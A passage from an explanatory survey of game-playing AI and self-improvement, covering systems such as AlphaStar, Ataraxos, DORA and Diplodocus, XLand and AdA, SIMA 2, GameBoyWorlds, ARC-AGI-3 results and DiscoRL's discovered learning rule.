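The other addition was the league, which needed no further human knowledge. DeepMind found that even fictitious self-play did not produce strong StarCraft players. AlphaStar's three main agents, one for each of the game's races, trained against themselves and past players, and played more often against the opponents that beat them most often. Three "main exploiters" trained only to beat the current main agents, and six "league exploiters" looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league. DeepMind periodically reset the exploiters so that they would find new attacks. In the smaller experiment, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824. Plain self-play also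 produced a high rating (1,519), but its win rate against the past version it did worst against averaged only 46%, compared with around 70% for the alternatives.

After 44 days of league training, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players with all three races, under limits on its speed and its view of the map. Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI* pointed out that AlphaStar couldn't beat the very best players. Its opponents did not know whom they were playing. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games did not directly test how well it would do against someone who played it repeatedly and looked for weaknesses.

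### Stratego and Generals.io: less help, better algorithms

DeepMind wrote that without prior knowledge there would be "almost no chance" of finding successful strategies in a game as complex as StarCraft. Nobody has yet shown otherwise for StarCraft, but later systems have mastered other games with hidden information at much lower cost and with little or no human help.

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. There are over 10³³ possible arrangements. DeepMind (2022) reported that its self-taught program DeepNash had reached an all-time top-three ranking on the largest online Stratego site, but according to Sokota and colleagues, the best human players were still better. Their program, Ataraxos, later played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, winning 15, drawing 4 and losing 1.

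Ataraxos learned from 163 million games against itself and no human games. To stop it from cycling between strategies, its designers limited how far each update could change the policy and added a penalty for straying from random play. With these measures, a rock-paper-scissors learner that always plays rock would shift only part of the way towards paper, and would spiral in towards playing each move a third of the time. Early in training the penalty is strong and the updates are large, and both shrink as play improves. If the penalty fades too soon, the program improves quickly but stops varying its play. It then learns little and is often easy to exploit.

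The program also searches during a match. A second network, trained on the self-play games, predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. Ataraxos samples many of these predictions, plays each candidate move forward under them, and uses the average results to make one further training-style update to its policy for that move alone. The system cost a few thousand dollars to train. Its main training run used about 1/500 of the computing cost of the earlier Stratego effort and 1/30 of the games, so better algorithms and a fast simulator achieved what a much larger budget had not. Playing twenty games against one expert is a milder test than facing the trained adversaries that beat KataGo, though Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and the program could not adapt to him.

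Generals.io is closer to StarCraft. Two players expand their territory in real time, mostly out of each other's sight, until one captures the other's base. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program for seven days on four GPUs, using only wins and losses as the reward. It practiced only against its current self, without a league. It beat the two highest-rated humans 189–67 and 32–18. It also won 22 of 23 games against an earlier program that had imitated experts and used extra rewards, and lost the other because of a dropped connection.

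For matches, Straka and colleagues used a running average of the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand training rounds. From early in training, this averaged network was on average 65 Elo points stronger than the latest network. They suggest that it retains skills against opponents the latest network no longer meets. If so, averaging could substitute for a league of past players while requiring very little computation.

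The one remaining piece of human guidance was the distance between the bases. Two players moving at random on a full-sized map almost never capture a base, so Straka and colleagues began with the bases 2 to 6 steps apart and moved them further apart in stages. They also tested extra rewards for intermediate progress. These put the program 150 Elo points ahead after a day of training but only 90 ahead after two, which suggests that in this game such rewards mainly save time. This may not be true of StarCraft, which has far more kinds of unit and action than Generals.io.

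### Starting practice from recorded positions

Recorded games can also help a learner that doesn't imitate them. Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, start a fraction of practice games from positions in existing data and the rest from the normal beginning. The learner reaches interesting situations at once and works out for itself what to do there. The data must cover varied situations, but they can come from players who chose poor strategies.

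They tested this on small card games in which the learner had to walk across a grid to a particular square to play each card, with no time for a wrong step. The recorded games came from a script that walked correctly but chose its cards at random. With walks of 20 steps, learners using ordinary self-play learned nothing useful in Goofspiel, a bidding game, while those that started from recorded positions kept improving.

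Practising from recorded positions can teach a flawed strategy when a game has hidden information. Suppose the second player has to guess which of two secret moves the first player made. In a real game, the odds depend on the first player's strategy, but when play starts from recorded positions, the data fix them. In a game designed to expose this problem, a learner that practised only from recorded positions settled on a strategy that a good opponent could exploit. Mixing in games played from the normal start, and labelling each game's type in the input, largely solved the problem. David Wu's practice positions for KataGo did not carry this risk because Go has no hidden information. Lanier and colleagues used no human games, and they still consider it computationally infeasible to find near-equilibrium play in games the size of StarCraft or Dota.

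### Diplomacy: when the other players matter

The equilibrium guarantee requires two sides with opposed interests. It fails in driving, for example, where everyone keeping left is an equilibrium and so is everyone keeping right. Copies of one program that practise together will settle on one convention and never crash, but the program may then do terribly in a country that chose the other. With three or more players, the guarantee can fail even in a zero-sum game, because an equilibrium ensures only that no player can gain by changing strategy alone, and two opponents can change together.

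Diplomacy has both features. Seven players compete for territory in Europe, and although only one can win outright, they need each other's help. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they signal their intentions only through their moves. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA for this version without human games or extra rewards. A turn can offer more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders, so DORA's network proposes a short list. The program adds promising variations on the best of these by changing the orders of a few neighbouring units, calculates an approximate equilibrium among the candidates, and trains the network on the result.

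They first tested DORA on a two-player version, France against Austria, where the guarantee applies. It scored 78% against top human players, after a statistical adjustment for luck. But it had not reached an equilibrium. Like KataGo, it could be beaten by a program trained to exploit it, which won 86% of games against its strongest form.

The seven-player results were very different. Players share the points according to the square of the territory they hold, so seven equal players would average 14.3% each:

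| One player | Six opponents | Score of the one player |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot, based on human games | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from the second run | DORA from the first run | 3.2% |

DORA did slightly worse than average among human-like players, and human-like players did terribly among copies of DORA. Weak play alone can't explain this, since agents from two runs of the same algorithm also did badly against each other. Bakhtin and colleagues think each run found its own equilibrium. An order to support another unit works only if it exactly matches what that unit does, so players who expect different things of each other waste their moves.

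A follow-up, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, tested this with people. The new program, Diplodocus, also learned by self-play, but it chose moves to maximise

expected score − λ · (distance from human play)

Here the distance is between the program's move probabilities and those of a network that imitates people, and λ sets its weight. During training, Diplodocus treated the players as a mixture of types with different values of λ, some closer to human habits than others. It used a low value for its own moves, so that it could predict human behaviour in others without copying their mistakes. In a 200-game tournament, each game had one program and six people. Among the 43 participants with at least five games, one version of Diplodocus ranked first, with an average score of 27%, and DORA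 ranked 32nd, with 13%. The margins of error are too wide to say that Diplodocus was better than the best people, but it clearly did better than DORA.

### What human knowledge contributed

| System | Human knowledge of the game | Algorithms and computing power |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | Shaped reward, scripted purchases, restricted heroes | Very large amounts of practice, some of it against older versions |
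| AlphaStar | Human games, used throughout training | League with exploiters |
| Ataraxos | No human games; separate networks for arranging and moving pieces | Damped updates, search over guesses about hidden pieces |
| Generals.io program | Bases that start close together | Fast simulator, averaged parameters |
| DORA | The assumption that good orders often resemble other good orders | Equilibrium calculation on each turn |
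| Diplodocus | Human games as an anchor | The same kind of search, with a penalty for unusual play |

In the two-sided games, human knowledge mostly helped the learner find its first successes, or strategies it would otherwise have abandoned. The rules of these games determine which strategies work, so more practice or a better algorithm can in principle replace this help, as happened in Stratego. In seven-player Diplomacy, the rules don't determine which conventions the other players follow. Bakhtin and colleagues argue that self-play from scratch therefore can't guarantee good results with human players, even with infinite computing power. As an extreme example, they say that programs that invented their own language would almost certainly not arrive at English.

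A system that has to work with people is in the same position, however good its simulator is. It could learn their conventions from recordings, as Diplodocus did, or by dealing with people directly. But people can't play 163 million games, so a system that learned from them directly would get far less practice than all the self-taught systems depended on.

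## Agents trained on many games

A system that could learn an unfamiliar game in a few attempts would not need to play millions of games against itself. AlphaZero and MuZero could not do this, because both trained a new network for every game. Training on varied levels made agents more reliable in the Procgen games, but only within each game. From 2021, DeepMind trained each agent on a huge number of different games, then tested it on one it had never played.

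### XLand: games assembled from simple statements

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained in XLand, a program that generates three-dimensional worlds and the games to play in them. Each world is a walled area of floors and ramps containing cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. Up to three players move around it. Each player has a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or removes an object or another player for three seconds. A 9-by-9 grid of tiles allows more than 10^16 layouts.

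Each player in a game has a goal, which the program builds from true-or-false statements about the world. A statement might be that the player is holding a purple sphere, or that a yellow cube is not on the red floor. The program joins statements with "and" to make an option, and joins options with "or" to make a goal. The player earns one point at every step at which the goal is true:

r(s) = max over options i of [min over statements j in option i of φ_ij(s)]

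Here φ_ij(s) is 1 if statement j of option i is true in state s, and 0 if false. The minimum is 1 only when every statement in an option is true, and the maximum is 1 when at least one option is satisfied. A game lasts two minutes, or 900 steps, so a player can score at most 900.

Hide and seek takes one statement per player, "I see the opponent" for the seeker and "the opponent does not see me" for the hider. Stooke and colleagues calculate that choosing from about 200 statements, with three options of three statements each, gives more than 10^37 different two-player games. Many of these games differ only in which object has to be near which, and all of them involve moving things around, seeing and being seen.

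The agent sees the world from its own position and receives its own goal as input, but not its opponents' goals or its score. It has to infer from the picture whether it is succeeding.

### Choosing tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard

An agent learns little from a task it always fails or always solves, and most tasks drawn at random from such a large space are one or the other. XLand therefore tests each candidate task before using it. The current agent plays the task ten times, and so does a control agent that acts at random. The task enters training only if all of these hold:

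- The agent seldom gets a high score, so there is something left to learn.
- The agent nearly always beats the control agent by a set margin, so its actions already make some difference.
- The control agent scores poorly, so luck is not enough.

As an example, Stooke and colleagues describe thresholds that would reject a task if the agent scored above 450 in any of the ten games, failed to beat the control agent by 2 points in all ten, or if the control agent averaged 5 points or more. The best thresholds change as the agent improves, so DeepMind trained several agents at once, each with its own. From time to time the program replaced a weaker agent with a copy of a stronger one and slightly altered the copy's thresholds.

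This filter works because XLand contains easier variants of almost every game. An agent that can't yet bring two objects together can first practise standing near one of them. Montezuma's Revenge, where MuZero scored 0, has no easier variants to practise on.

DeepMind trained five generations of agents. Each generation after the first began by imitating the best agent of the previous one, and that agent also joined the pool of opponents. The first two generations practised repeatedly reaching a goal and then undoing it, because agents that only tried to keep a goal satisfied tended to avoid disturbing anything. In a test of the later training set-up, removing the filter on training tasks cut performance by about 65%. Agents trained from scratch with neither the filter nor the practice at undoing goals learned nothing useful.

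### What the XLand agents did in new games

The final agent earned at least one point out of a possible 900 in 95% of the test tasks. People could not have solved the others either, since some required making an opponent pick something up. Earning one point shows little, so a better guide is the agent's performance on 42 games that the researchers wrote by hand and kept out of training, including versions of hide and seek, capture the flag and king of the hill. The agent averaged 585 points on these, which is at least 65% of the best possible score.

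Hide and seek gives particularly clear evidence of transfer. The researchers saved 13 versions of the agent from the last generation's training and had each play every other. Later versions were better at both hiding and seeking, although none had trained on hide and seek or against one another. They had, however, played many games in which one player's goal was to see another who was busy with something else.

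When the agent had no ready solution, it often experimented. In one game the target stood on an upper floor with no ramp, a situation that never occurred in training. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, then froze the slab in place and walked up it. Another game required the agent to put a purple cube near both a black cube and a yellow cube while keeping the black and yellow cubes apart. The agent rearranged the cubes for most of a minute, reached a correct arrangement and then left it alone. Stooke and colleagues suggest that this experimentation is a general fallback habit. Such a habit could produce the behaviour without any understanding of ramps.

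The agent's failures reflected the limits of its training worlds. No training world had a pit that a player couldn't climb out of, and in a game with a chasm, the agent fell in and stayed there. It also failed when it needed to build several ramps. When another player was following it, the agent failed to lead that player to a particular floor, because this required finding out how the other player behaved.

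Further practice on one game at a time raised the agent's average score on a selection of the hand-written games from 39% to 77% of the 900-point maximum. The agent trained for 100 million more steps on each game, which took about 30 minutes. Agents that started from random weights averaged 9% after the same training, and most of them never scored. Earlier practice on other games had clearly made new ones quicker to learn, but 100 million steps is far more play than a person would need.

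### AdA: learning in a few attempts with fixed weights

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) describes a successor to XLand aimed at learning on a human timescale. It added a new kind of rule to the worlds. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. The game can hide some or all of these rules from the player, who then has to discover them by experimenting.

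Their agent, AdA, gets several attempts at each task, lasting 10 to 40 seconds each. The world returns to its starting state between attempts, but the agent's memory does not. In simplified form, the memory m changes at each step according to

m(t+1) = F_θ(m(t), o(t), a(t), r(t))

where o is what the agent sees, a its action, r the reward and θ the network's weights. During training, reinforcement learning adjusts θ across billions of tasks. An agent that uses its first attempt to find out which objects combine will score more on the later ones, so training favours weights that make good use of memory. During testing θ stays fixed and only m changes. The agent's behaviour still improves from one attempt to the next, because its memory now contains what happened before.

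In the terms used earlier for self-improvement, m is what the learner has acquired and θ contains the procedure for updating m. Training AdA therefore improved a learning procedure, which training the noughts-and-crosses program never does. The improvement was limited because the method for training θ stayed as DeepMind wrote it. AdA also lost its memory after each task, so nothing it discovered in one test could help it in the next.

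Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 1,000 generated tasks it had not trained on, and extra attempts raised its score on more than 80% of them. They also compared it with people on 30 hand-written tasks. Both improved with more attempts, AdA at least as steeply as the people. Some people complained of lag, so their absolute scores may be too low, but AdA's rate of improvement still looked similar to theirs after the researchers adjusted for each side's best score.

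People could use one object to push another, but AdA could not, because that situation almost never arose in its training. AdA solved some tasks that people didn't, probably because the controls were demanding. In another test, the researchers showed AdA a person's demonstration from its own point of view before it tried a task. This sometimes worked very well, but it couldn't make up for experience that was missing from training.

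AdA learned new tasks quickly only after learning slowly for 100 billion steps, which would take more than a century of play at normal speed. By Chollet's measure of intelligence, which accounts for the experience used, it does well on each new task taken alone but badly once its training is counted.

### What AdA's speed depended on

Larger networks adapted better. When the researchers increased the main part of AdA's network from 6 million to 265 million parameters, scores rose in a nearly straight line on logarithmic scales. Size helped most when the agent had many attempts, and on the tasks that were hardest for it. Longer memory had a similar effect. A simple recurrent network, which compresses its past into one running summary, failed to adapt, while networks that could look back at separate moments succeeded.

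When trained from scratch, the largest network did much worse than one with 23 million parameters. It overtook the smaller network only when it began its training by imitating a small network that was already trained.

To test the effect of variety, the researchers compared a pool of 200 million tasks (4,000 worlds combined with 50,000 games) with one of 25 billion (50,000 worlds and 500,000 games). At each network size, agents trained on the larger pool did better on unfamiliar tasks, and the larger network benefited more. Evidently, a large network can overfit even to 200 million tasks. The content of the tasks also mattered, since larger networks gained less when the training worlds were simple.

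DeepMind again chose the training tasks automatically. The better of two methods kept an archive of tasks with high estimated regret, meaning a large gap between what the agent scored and what it could have scored. Both methods clearly beat random choice, and the tasks they chose grew more complex as AdA improved.

When AdA was trained with at most six attempts per task, its scores within a task also stopped rising after about 13 attempts. With up to 24 attempts in training and a longer memory, it kept improving for over 30 minutes. How long it kept improving therefore depended heavily on how long its designers had let it practise on each task during training.

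### SIMA 2: practice set and scored by other models

XLand's tasks need a programmer to define success, but commercial video games rarely offer a convenient way to test whether a player has, say, built a shelter. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) therefore has language models set the tasks and judge the results. The SIMA 2 agent is itself a version of DeepMind's Gemini model. It sees the screen, receives instructions in ordinary language, and plays with a simulated keyboard and mouse.

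In self-directed practice, one model looks at the game and proposes a task, SIMA 2 attempts it, and a reward model scores the attempt. SIMA 2 then trains on the scored attempts. DeepMind reports that SIMA 2 learned new skills this way in games it had not previously trained on, without human demonstrations of those games.

A model can also generate the practice worlds. Genie 3 creates an interactive world from a text description or a starting image and responds to the player's controls in real time. SIMA 2 practised and improved in lifelike worlds made by Genie 3. Nobody has to program each world, but the worlds have no rules that determine success, so judging success depends entirely on the reward model. They are also only as faithful to reality as Genie 3 is, which is the weakness Sutton points out in simulators in his big-world argument.

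SIMA 2 had already learned from human data before it did what DeepMind describes as learning "from scratch in a new environment". Most of its game training data came from people. Some played freely and described their actions afterwards. Others worked in pairs, with one person giving instructions and the other carrying them out. Gemini added written reasoning to a small set of good examples. In a later reinforcement learning stage, most tasks came from people who explored the games and suggested things to do. People also judged recorded attempts, and DeepMind used their judgements to calibrate its reward models. SIMA 2 also drew on Gemini's knowledge from human text and images, which let it follow instructions in French or in emojis even though its game training was only in English.

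*SIMA 2* reports that the agent roughly doubled its predecessor's success rate and came close to human players in the games it trained on, though it remained weaker at combat and gathering resources. The predecessor had learned language only from descriptions of gameplay and could not reason in words. The new agent's results come mainly from its Gemini base model and human data, so they are not evidence about self-directed practice.

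### How far the range of tasks could grow

In XLand and AdA, the tasks became harder without anyone scheduling the increase. XLand's filter moved the agents towards stronger opponents and more competitive games as they improved. But every task came from a space that people had defined. AdA's designers drew its 25 billion tasks before training began, and the automatic method could only pick from them. Further progress could not have produced a game about trade, or even a world with an inescapable pit. Stooke and colleagues call their process potentially open-ended, but limited by what XLand can express and by the agent's network.

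SIMA 2 has looser limits. Gemini can propose any task it can put into words, and Genie 3 can produce worlds that nobody listed in advance, so the set of tasks can grow during practice without human authors. The output of both models still depends on their earlier training, and SIMA 2's progress in these experiments did not improve either of them. The SIMA Team hopes for a cycle in which agents and world models improve together, which would come closer to open-endedness.

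### GameBoyWorlds: self-improvement without a reliable judge

*GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether existing methods let an agent improve at real games with no human help beyond its initial training. It uses ten Game Boy games from five series, including Pokémon, Zelda and Bomberman. The agent may practise on the first game of each series but gets no demonstrations, manuals or game-specific rewards. It then attempts 50 short tasks in each of the ten games, such as unlocking a door or hitting a switch with a bomb.

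Without practice, the best model tested, Gemini-3.6-Flash, completed 49.3% of the tasks. The models often misjudged where things were on the screen or pressed a button at the wrong moment. Ashok and colleagues tested light, inexpensive models, so stronger ones may well score higher. They then tried three ways of improving an open model, Gemma-4-31B:

| Method | Average tasks completed |
|---|---|
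| No practice | 40.7% |
| Learn to predict the next screen, and choose the button with the best prediction | About 39% |
| Invent tasks, practise them, and train on attempts judged successful | 22.6% |
| Seek out surprising screens, and write a guide from them | 41.5% |

The first method failed because its predicted screens were too inaccurate to guide play. MuZero avoided this problem by predicting only rewards, moves and results, but here there was no reward to predict.

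Inventing tasks did much worse, cutting the success rate in Pokémon Crystal from 36% to 4%. The method resembles SIMA 2's practice loop, except that the agent judged its own attempts. Ashok and colleagues suspect that the agent often accepted failures as successes and then trained on them. SIMA 2's separate reward models, calibrated with human judgements, may explain why a similar loop worked there, although no experiment has compared the two directly. Schaul's condition that feedback must be accurate is hard to meet even for a task as simple as reaching a door.

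The third method rewarded a separate learner for reaching screens unlike those it had already seen. A model then analyzed the most surprising parts of play and wrote notes on what they showed, such as that a player must select the eye icon before inspecting an item. With these notes, the success rate rose from 72% to 88% in one Bomberman game but fell by more than a quarter in one detective game, leaving almost no gain on average.

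In a second test, models play a whole game from start to finish. Frontier models can answer nearly every question about how to progress through the official Pokémon games, because their training data includes text about them. They answered fewer than 30% correctly for two fan-made versions with new regions. An agent built on Gemini-3.6-Flash began Pokémon Red by planning to trigger a scene it had not yet encountered, and it soon got its first Pokémon and won a battle. In the fan-made Pokémon Brown, the same agent wandered around the starting town and never went south to the next one, where it could have got its first Pokémon. Success at a famous game can therefore reflect a model's prior knowledge more than its ability to learn.

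### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 avoids that problem by using games made for the test. It is one of a series of tests Chollet devised to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The games are turn-based puzzles with no stated rules or goal, so a player must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports that people can solve all of the games. (This means that each game is solvable, not that everyone solves every game.) The results for AI systems depend heavily on what a system may remember:

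| System | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Keeps only the notes it chooses to write | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Keeps its earlier reasoning, with long histories condensed | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Runs with the model provider's own adapter | 100% |
| Tufa Labs, competition winner | Runs offline | 72.56% |

Faisal (2026) reports the last two scores in *ARC Prize 2026*. According to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%.

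Memory had already helped an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score tripled when it could keep its reasoning and condense long histories. In one game, where no leading model had got past the first level under the official set-up, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the two settings enabled. This fits the result from AdA that adapting within a task depends on what an agent can carry from one attempt to the next.

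GPT-6 Astra also learned efficiently, needing fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize found that it turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and used its own shorthand to record the puzzle's state and plan moves. The objection that machines need far more practice than people therefore no longer holds for new puzzles of this kind.

This ability may not have come from practice on varied games, because GPT-6 Astra is a language model and already had an enormous amount of human knowledge when it attempted these puzzles. The puzzles are designed to limit that advantage by requiring only basic ideas, such as that of an object. But a model can also learn general skills from human text, such as forming hypotheses and keeping careful notes, and it is hard to design a puzzle where those skills don't help.

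Ashok and colleagues object that the ARC-AGI-3 games are simple and show the player everything at once, unlike Pokémon Brown. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the result impressive but expects the model to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks and to do best where answers can be checked. He says the key unknown is how robust the model's rule-building is. The result is also limited as evidence of self-improvement because Astra's weights do not change. Its notes and reasoning help it within one game, but solving a hundred of these games leaves it no better at learning the next.

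## DiscoRL: a learning rule discovered by playing games

AdA learned how to learn, but its procedure was part of one agent's weights and worked only with that agent's view of its world and its controls. DiscoRL, a DeepMind system, produces a learning rule that is separate from any player. Researchers can use the rule to train a new network, starting from random weights, on a game with a different screen and different buttons. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) described it in the journal Nature, in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. (David Silver is a co-author. Junhyuk Oh has since joined Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, to run reinforcement learning, according to Kahn.)

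Researchers had tried to automate the design of learning rules before. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh, Hessel and colleagues trained a rule on toy environments alone and found that it could teach agents to play Atari games at a "non-trivial" level. But *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022) pointed out that many attempts to learn a general rule had failed to beat hand-written ones.

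### What the rule replaces

The game players described so far all learned by rules that people wrote. The noughts-and-crosses program moves its estimate for a position towards its estimate for the next one. DQN, the method behind DeepMind's early Atari system, does much the same with a network that estimates the future reward Q from taking action a on screen s:

target for Q(s, a) = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

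Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next screen, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. People decided that the network should predict future reward, and they decided how to calculate a better estimate of it.

DiscoRL uses a second network, the meta-network, for much of this work. The meta-network takes in the agent's actions, rewards and predictions over a stretch of play and produces targets for the agent, which are the probabilities it should have given each action and the values its predictions should have had. The meta-network does not receive the screen image, which helps the same rule work in games that look nothing alike.

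The agent's predictions include 600 numbers to which the designers gave no meaning. The meta-network sets targets for these numbers, which are arbitrary at first but over time come to help agents learn. Oh and colleagues found that the numbers ended up carrying information about large rewards to come and about how random the agent's policy would soon be. The agent also makes an ordinary prediction of future reward, whose meaning the designers did specify.

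The rule also has a memory that carries over from one update to the next while an agent learns. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, used Catch, a simple game of catching a falling ball, to test what this memory contributes. With the memory working, agents learned well when Luo multiplied every reward by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo reset the memory to zero after every update, agents learned well only with factors from 1 to 1,000.

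### The two loops

Let θ stand for an agent's weights and η for the weights of the meta-network M. In the inner loop, the agent plays, the meta-network supplies targets, and training moves the agent's outputs towards them. In simplified form:

(π̂, ŷ) = M_η(actions, rewards, π, y)

θ′ = θ − α ∇_θ [distance(π̂, π) + distance(ŷ, y)]

π is the agent's action probabilities, y is its other predictions, and the hats mark the targets. The symbol ∇_θ means the direction of change in θ that would increase the bracket fastest, so subtracting it brings the outputs closer to the targets. The number α sets the size of the step.

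The outer loop measures the reward J that the updated agents earn, and changes the meta-network in the direction that would have increased it:

η′ = η + β ∇_η J(θ′)

This works because θ′ depends on η through the targets. Suppose a game has two buttons, and only the right one earns a point. An agent presses each button half the time, and each update moves it a tenth of the way to its target. If the meta-network sets a target of 0.6 for the right button, the agent's probability of pressing it rises to 0.51, and so does its average reward. A target of 0.7 would give 0.52. The outer loop therefore adjusts η to set a higher target after similar play in future, so the rule learns to make rewarded actions more likely without anyone having to write that into it.

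Hundreds of agents can play at once, each in its own game, while sharing one meta-network. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) reports that each DiscoRL agent learned for 20 million to 200 million steps before a new one replaced it. The rule therefore had to work for both beginners and experienced players.

In the notation used earlier for self-improvement, θ is part of what the learner has acquired, and η is part of φ, the procedure that updates it. Unlike AlphaZero, DiscoRL improves φ through experience. The outer loop corresponds to R, the method for changing φ. People wrote this loop, and it does not change.

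### From 57 games to 103

Oh and colleagues first ran the process on 57 Atari games, which produced a rule called Disco57. The best version needed about 600 million steps per game (34 billion in total), about three times the 200 million steps that an agent then used to learn each game in the Atari test. Discovery therefore took little effort compared with years of human research on algorithms.

New agents trained with Disco57 had an interquartile mean score (the average of the middle half of the results) of 13.86 on Atari, where a human tester's score counts as 1. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), this was higher than the scores of earlier hand-designed rules. It can't be compared directly with MuZero's score, because the two scores are different kinds of average and MuZero had far more training per game.

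The Atari score doesn't test transfer, since the rule was developed on the same 57 games. Oh and colleagues therefore used Disco57 unchanged to train agents on the 16 Procgen games and on DMLab-30, a set of 30 three-dimensional tasks. They then added both sets to the training games and discovered a new rule, Disco103, using 2,048 of Google's TPU cores for 60 hours. They tested both rules on three games that weren't used to discover either one: Crafter, in which players gather materials and make tools; NetHack, a dungeon game; and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

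Across these benchmarks, DiscoRL beat or was competitive with the best existing methods. It also worked for agents with far more parameters and training data than those used in discovery. Disco103 was the stronger rule. Oh and colleagues report that results improved as they increased the number, variety and complexity of the training games, and the total experience. Going from 57 games to 103 changed several of these at once, so that comparison alone can't separate the effect of variety from that of having more games.

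### Transferring a rule and transferring a policy

A policy transfers if an agent trained on some games can play a new one well, either at once or after a little practice, as the XLand agents did in hide and seek. A learning rule transfers if it trains a new agent to play the new game better than another rule would, given the same amount of play. Disco103 contains no skill at NetHack, so an agent trained with it starts out playing badly and still needs a lot of practice.

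DiscoRL's rule worked in games with different screens and controls, where an Atari player's policy would be useless. But hand-written rules had already transferred this way. AlphaZero used one algorithm for three board games, and PPO trained both OpenAI Five and the simulated ant. DiscoRL's advance was to use an automated search to find a rule with similar breadth and, on several benchmarks, better results. Oh and colleagues tested the rule only on games, whereas developers already use PPO to train language models.

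### How the rule did in other hands

Gaspard compared Disco103 with DQN on two standard control problems and four Atari games. The agents were small networks that practised for 4 million steps, and in the Atari games they received the contents of the console's memory instead of screen images. The study also tested GREMLIN, a rule that Gaspard discovered by DiscoRL's method on 16 games made from random neural networks. The table gives average scores over five agents, and higher is better:

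| Task | Rule before discovery | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 beat DQN on only two of the six tasks. It barely beat a random rule in Breakout, although Breakout was one of the games used to discover it. A rule discovered with large networks, screen images and long training may not suit small networks trained briefly. Five agents per task is also a small sample, and their scores varied widely.

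Luo found that Disco103 seemed to adapt faster than DQN because DQN was retraining on a larger store of old moves. When the controls in Catch were reversed halfway through training, agents using Disco103 recovered much faster than DQN, but most of the moves in DQN's store had been made under the old controls. With stores of equal size, DQN recovered slightly faster, and it was clearly faster when Luo emptied its store at the switch.

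Disco103 also did not solve the problem that MuZero failed to solve in Montezuma's Revenge. In DeepSea, a test in which a learner must make a long series of correct moves to reach the reward, it succeeded up to the same maximum length as DQN and another hand-written method. Luo also trained agents on Atari Pong, and all 30 runs stayed near the lowest possible score. Pong was one of the games used to discover the rule, so the most likely cause is Luo's reimplementation or its settings.

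Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, tested the rule on tasks with a partner who was also learning, which had not been part of its discovery. In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, agents trained with Disco103 averaged about 10 points with unfamiliar partners, compared with 3 for a version of PPO designed for teams. In a navigation task, short training with Disco103 raised the team's score, but when Luo and Li paired the agent with the original, untrained version of its partner, they found that the agent itself had got slightly worse. With eight times as much training, teams trained with Disco103 scored slightly higher than those trained with PPO but completed the task less often.

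### Has anyone used the rule to find a better one?

DiscoRL would count as recursive self-improvement only if a better rule made it easier to find the next one. This happens to some extent during discovery, because agents trained with a better rule become more skilled and provide experience from later stages of their games. But the procedure that updates the rule does not improve, and the rule's weights are frozen when discovery ends.

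People also chose the games, made game reward the measure of success, and decided which rules the search could express. Other researchers have begun to automate some of these choices. GREMLIN's random games were useful for training, since the resulting rule beat its untrained version on all 26 games in the study, including the six made by people, but DQN beat it on 25 of them. Gaspard's discovery run had only about 1/150 as many steps as Disco57's, so a longer one might do better. *DiscoGen* (2026) generates algorithm-design problems automatically, with hidden tasks for testing the solutions. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026), language models write the learning rules as code, although people set the network and the optimizer.

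Luo and Li started 48 more discovery runs from Disco103's weights, using tasks with a learning partner. They report mainly how far the weights moved, which doesn't show whether the new rules train agents better. A shorter round of extra training had small and mixed effects in Overcooked. The average score with unfamiliar partners fell by 0.36 when the training partner had learned from games shared with the agent, and rose by 0.21 when it had learned from separate games. Even a clear gain would show only that more training improves the rule, because the old rule would be the starting point and an outer loop designed by people would still do the improving.

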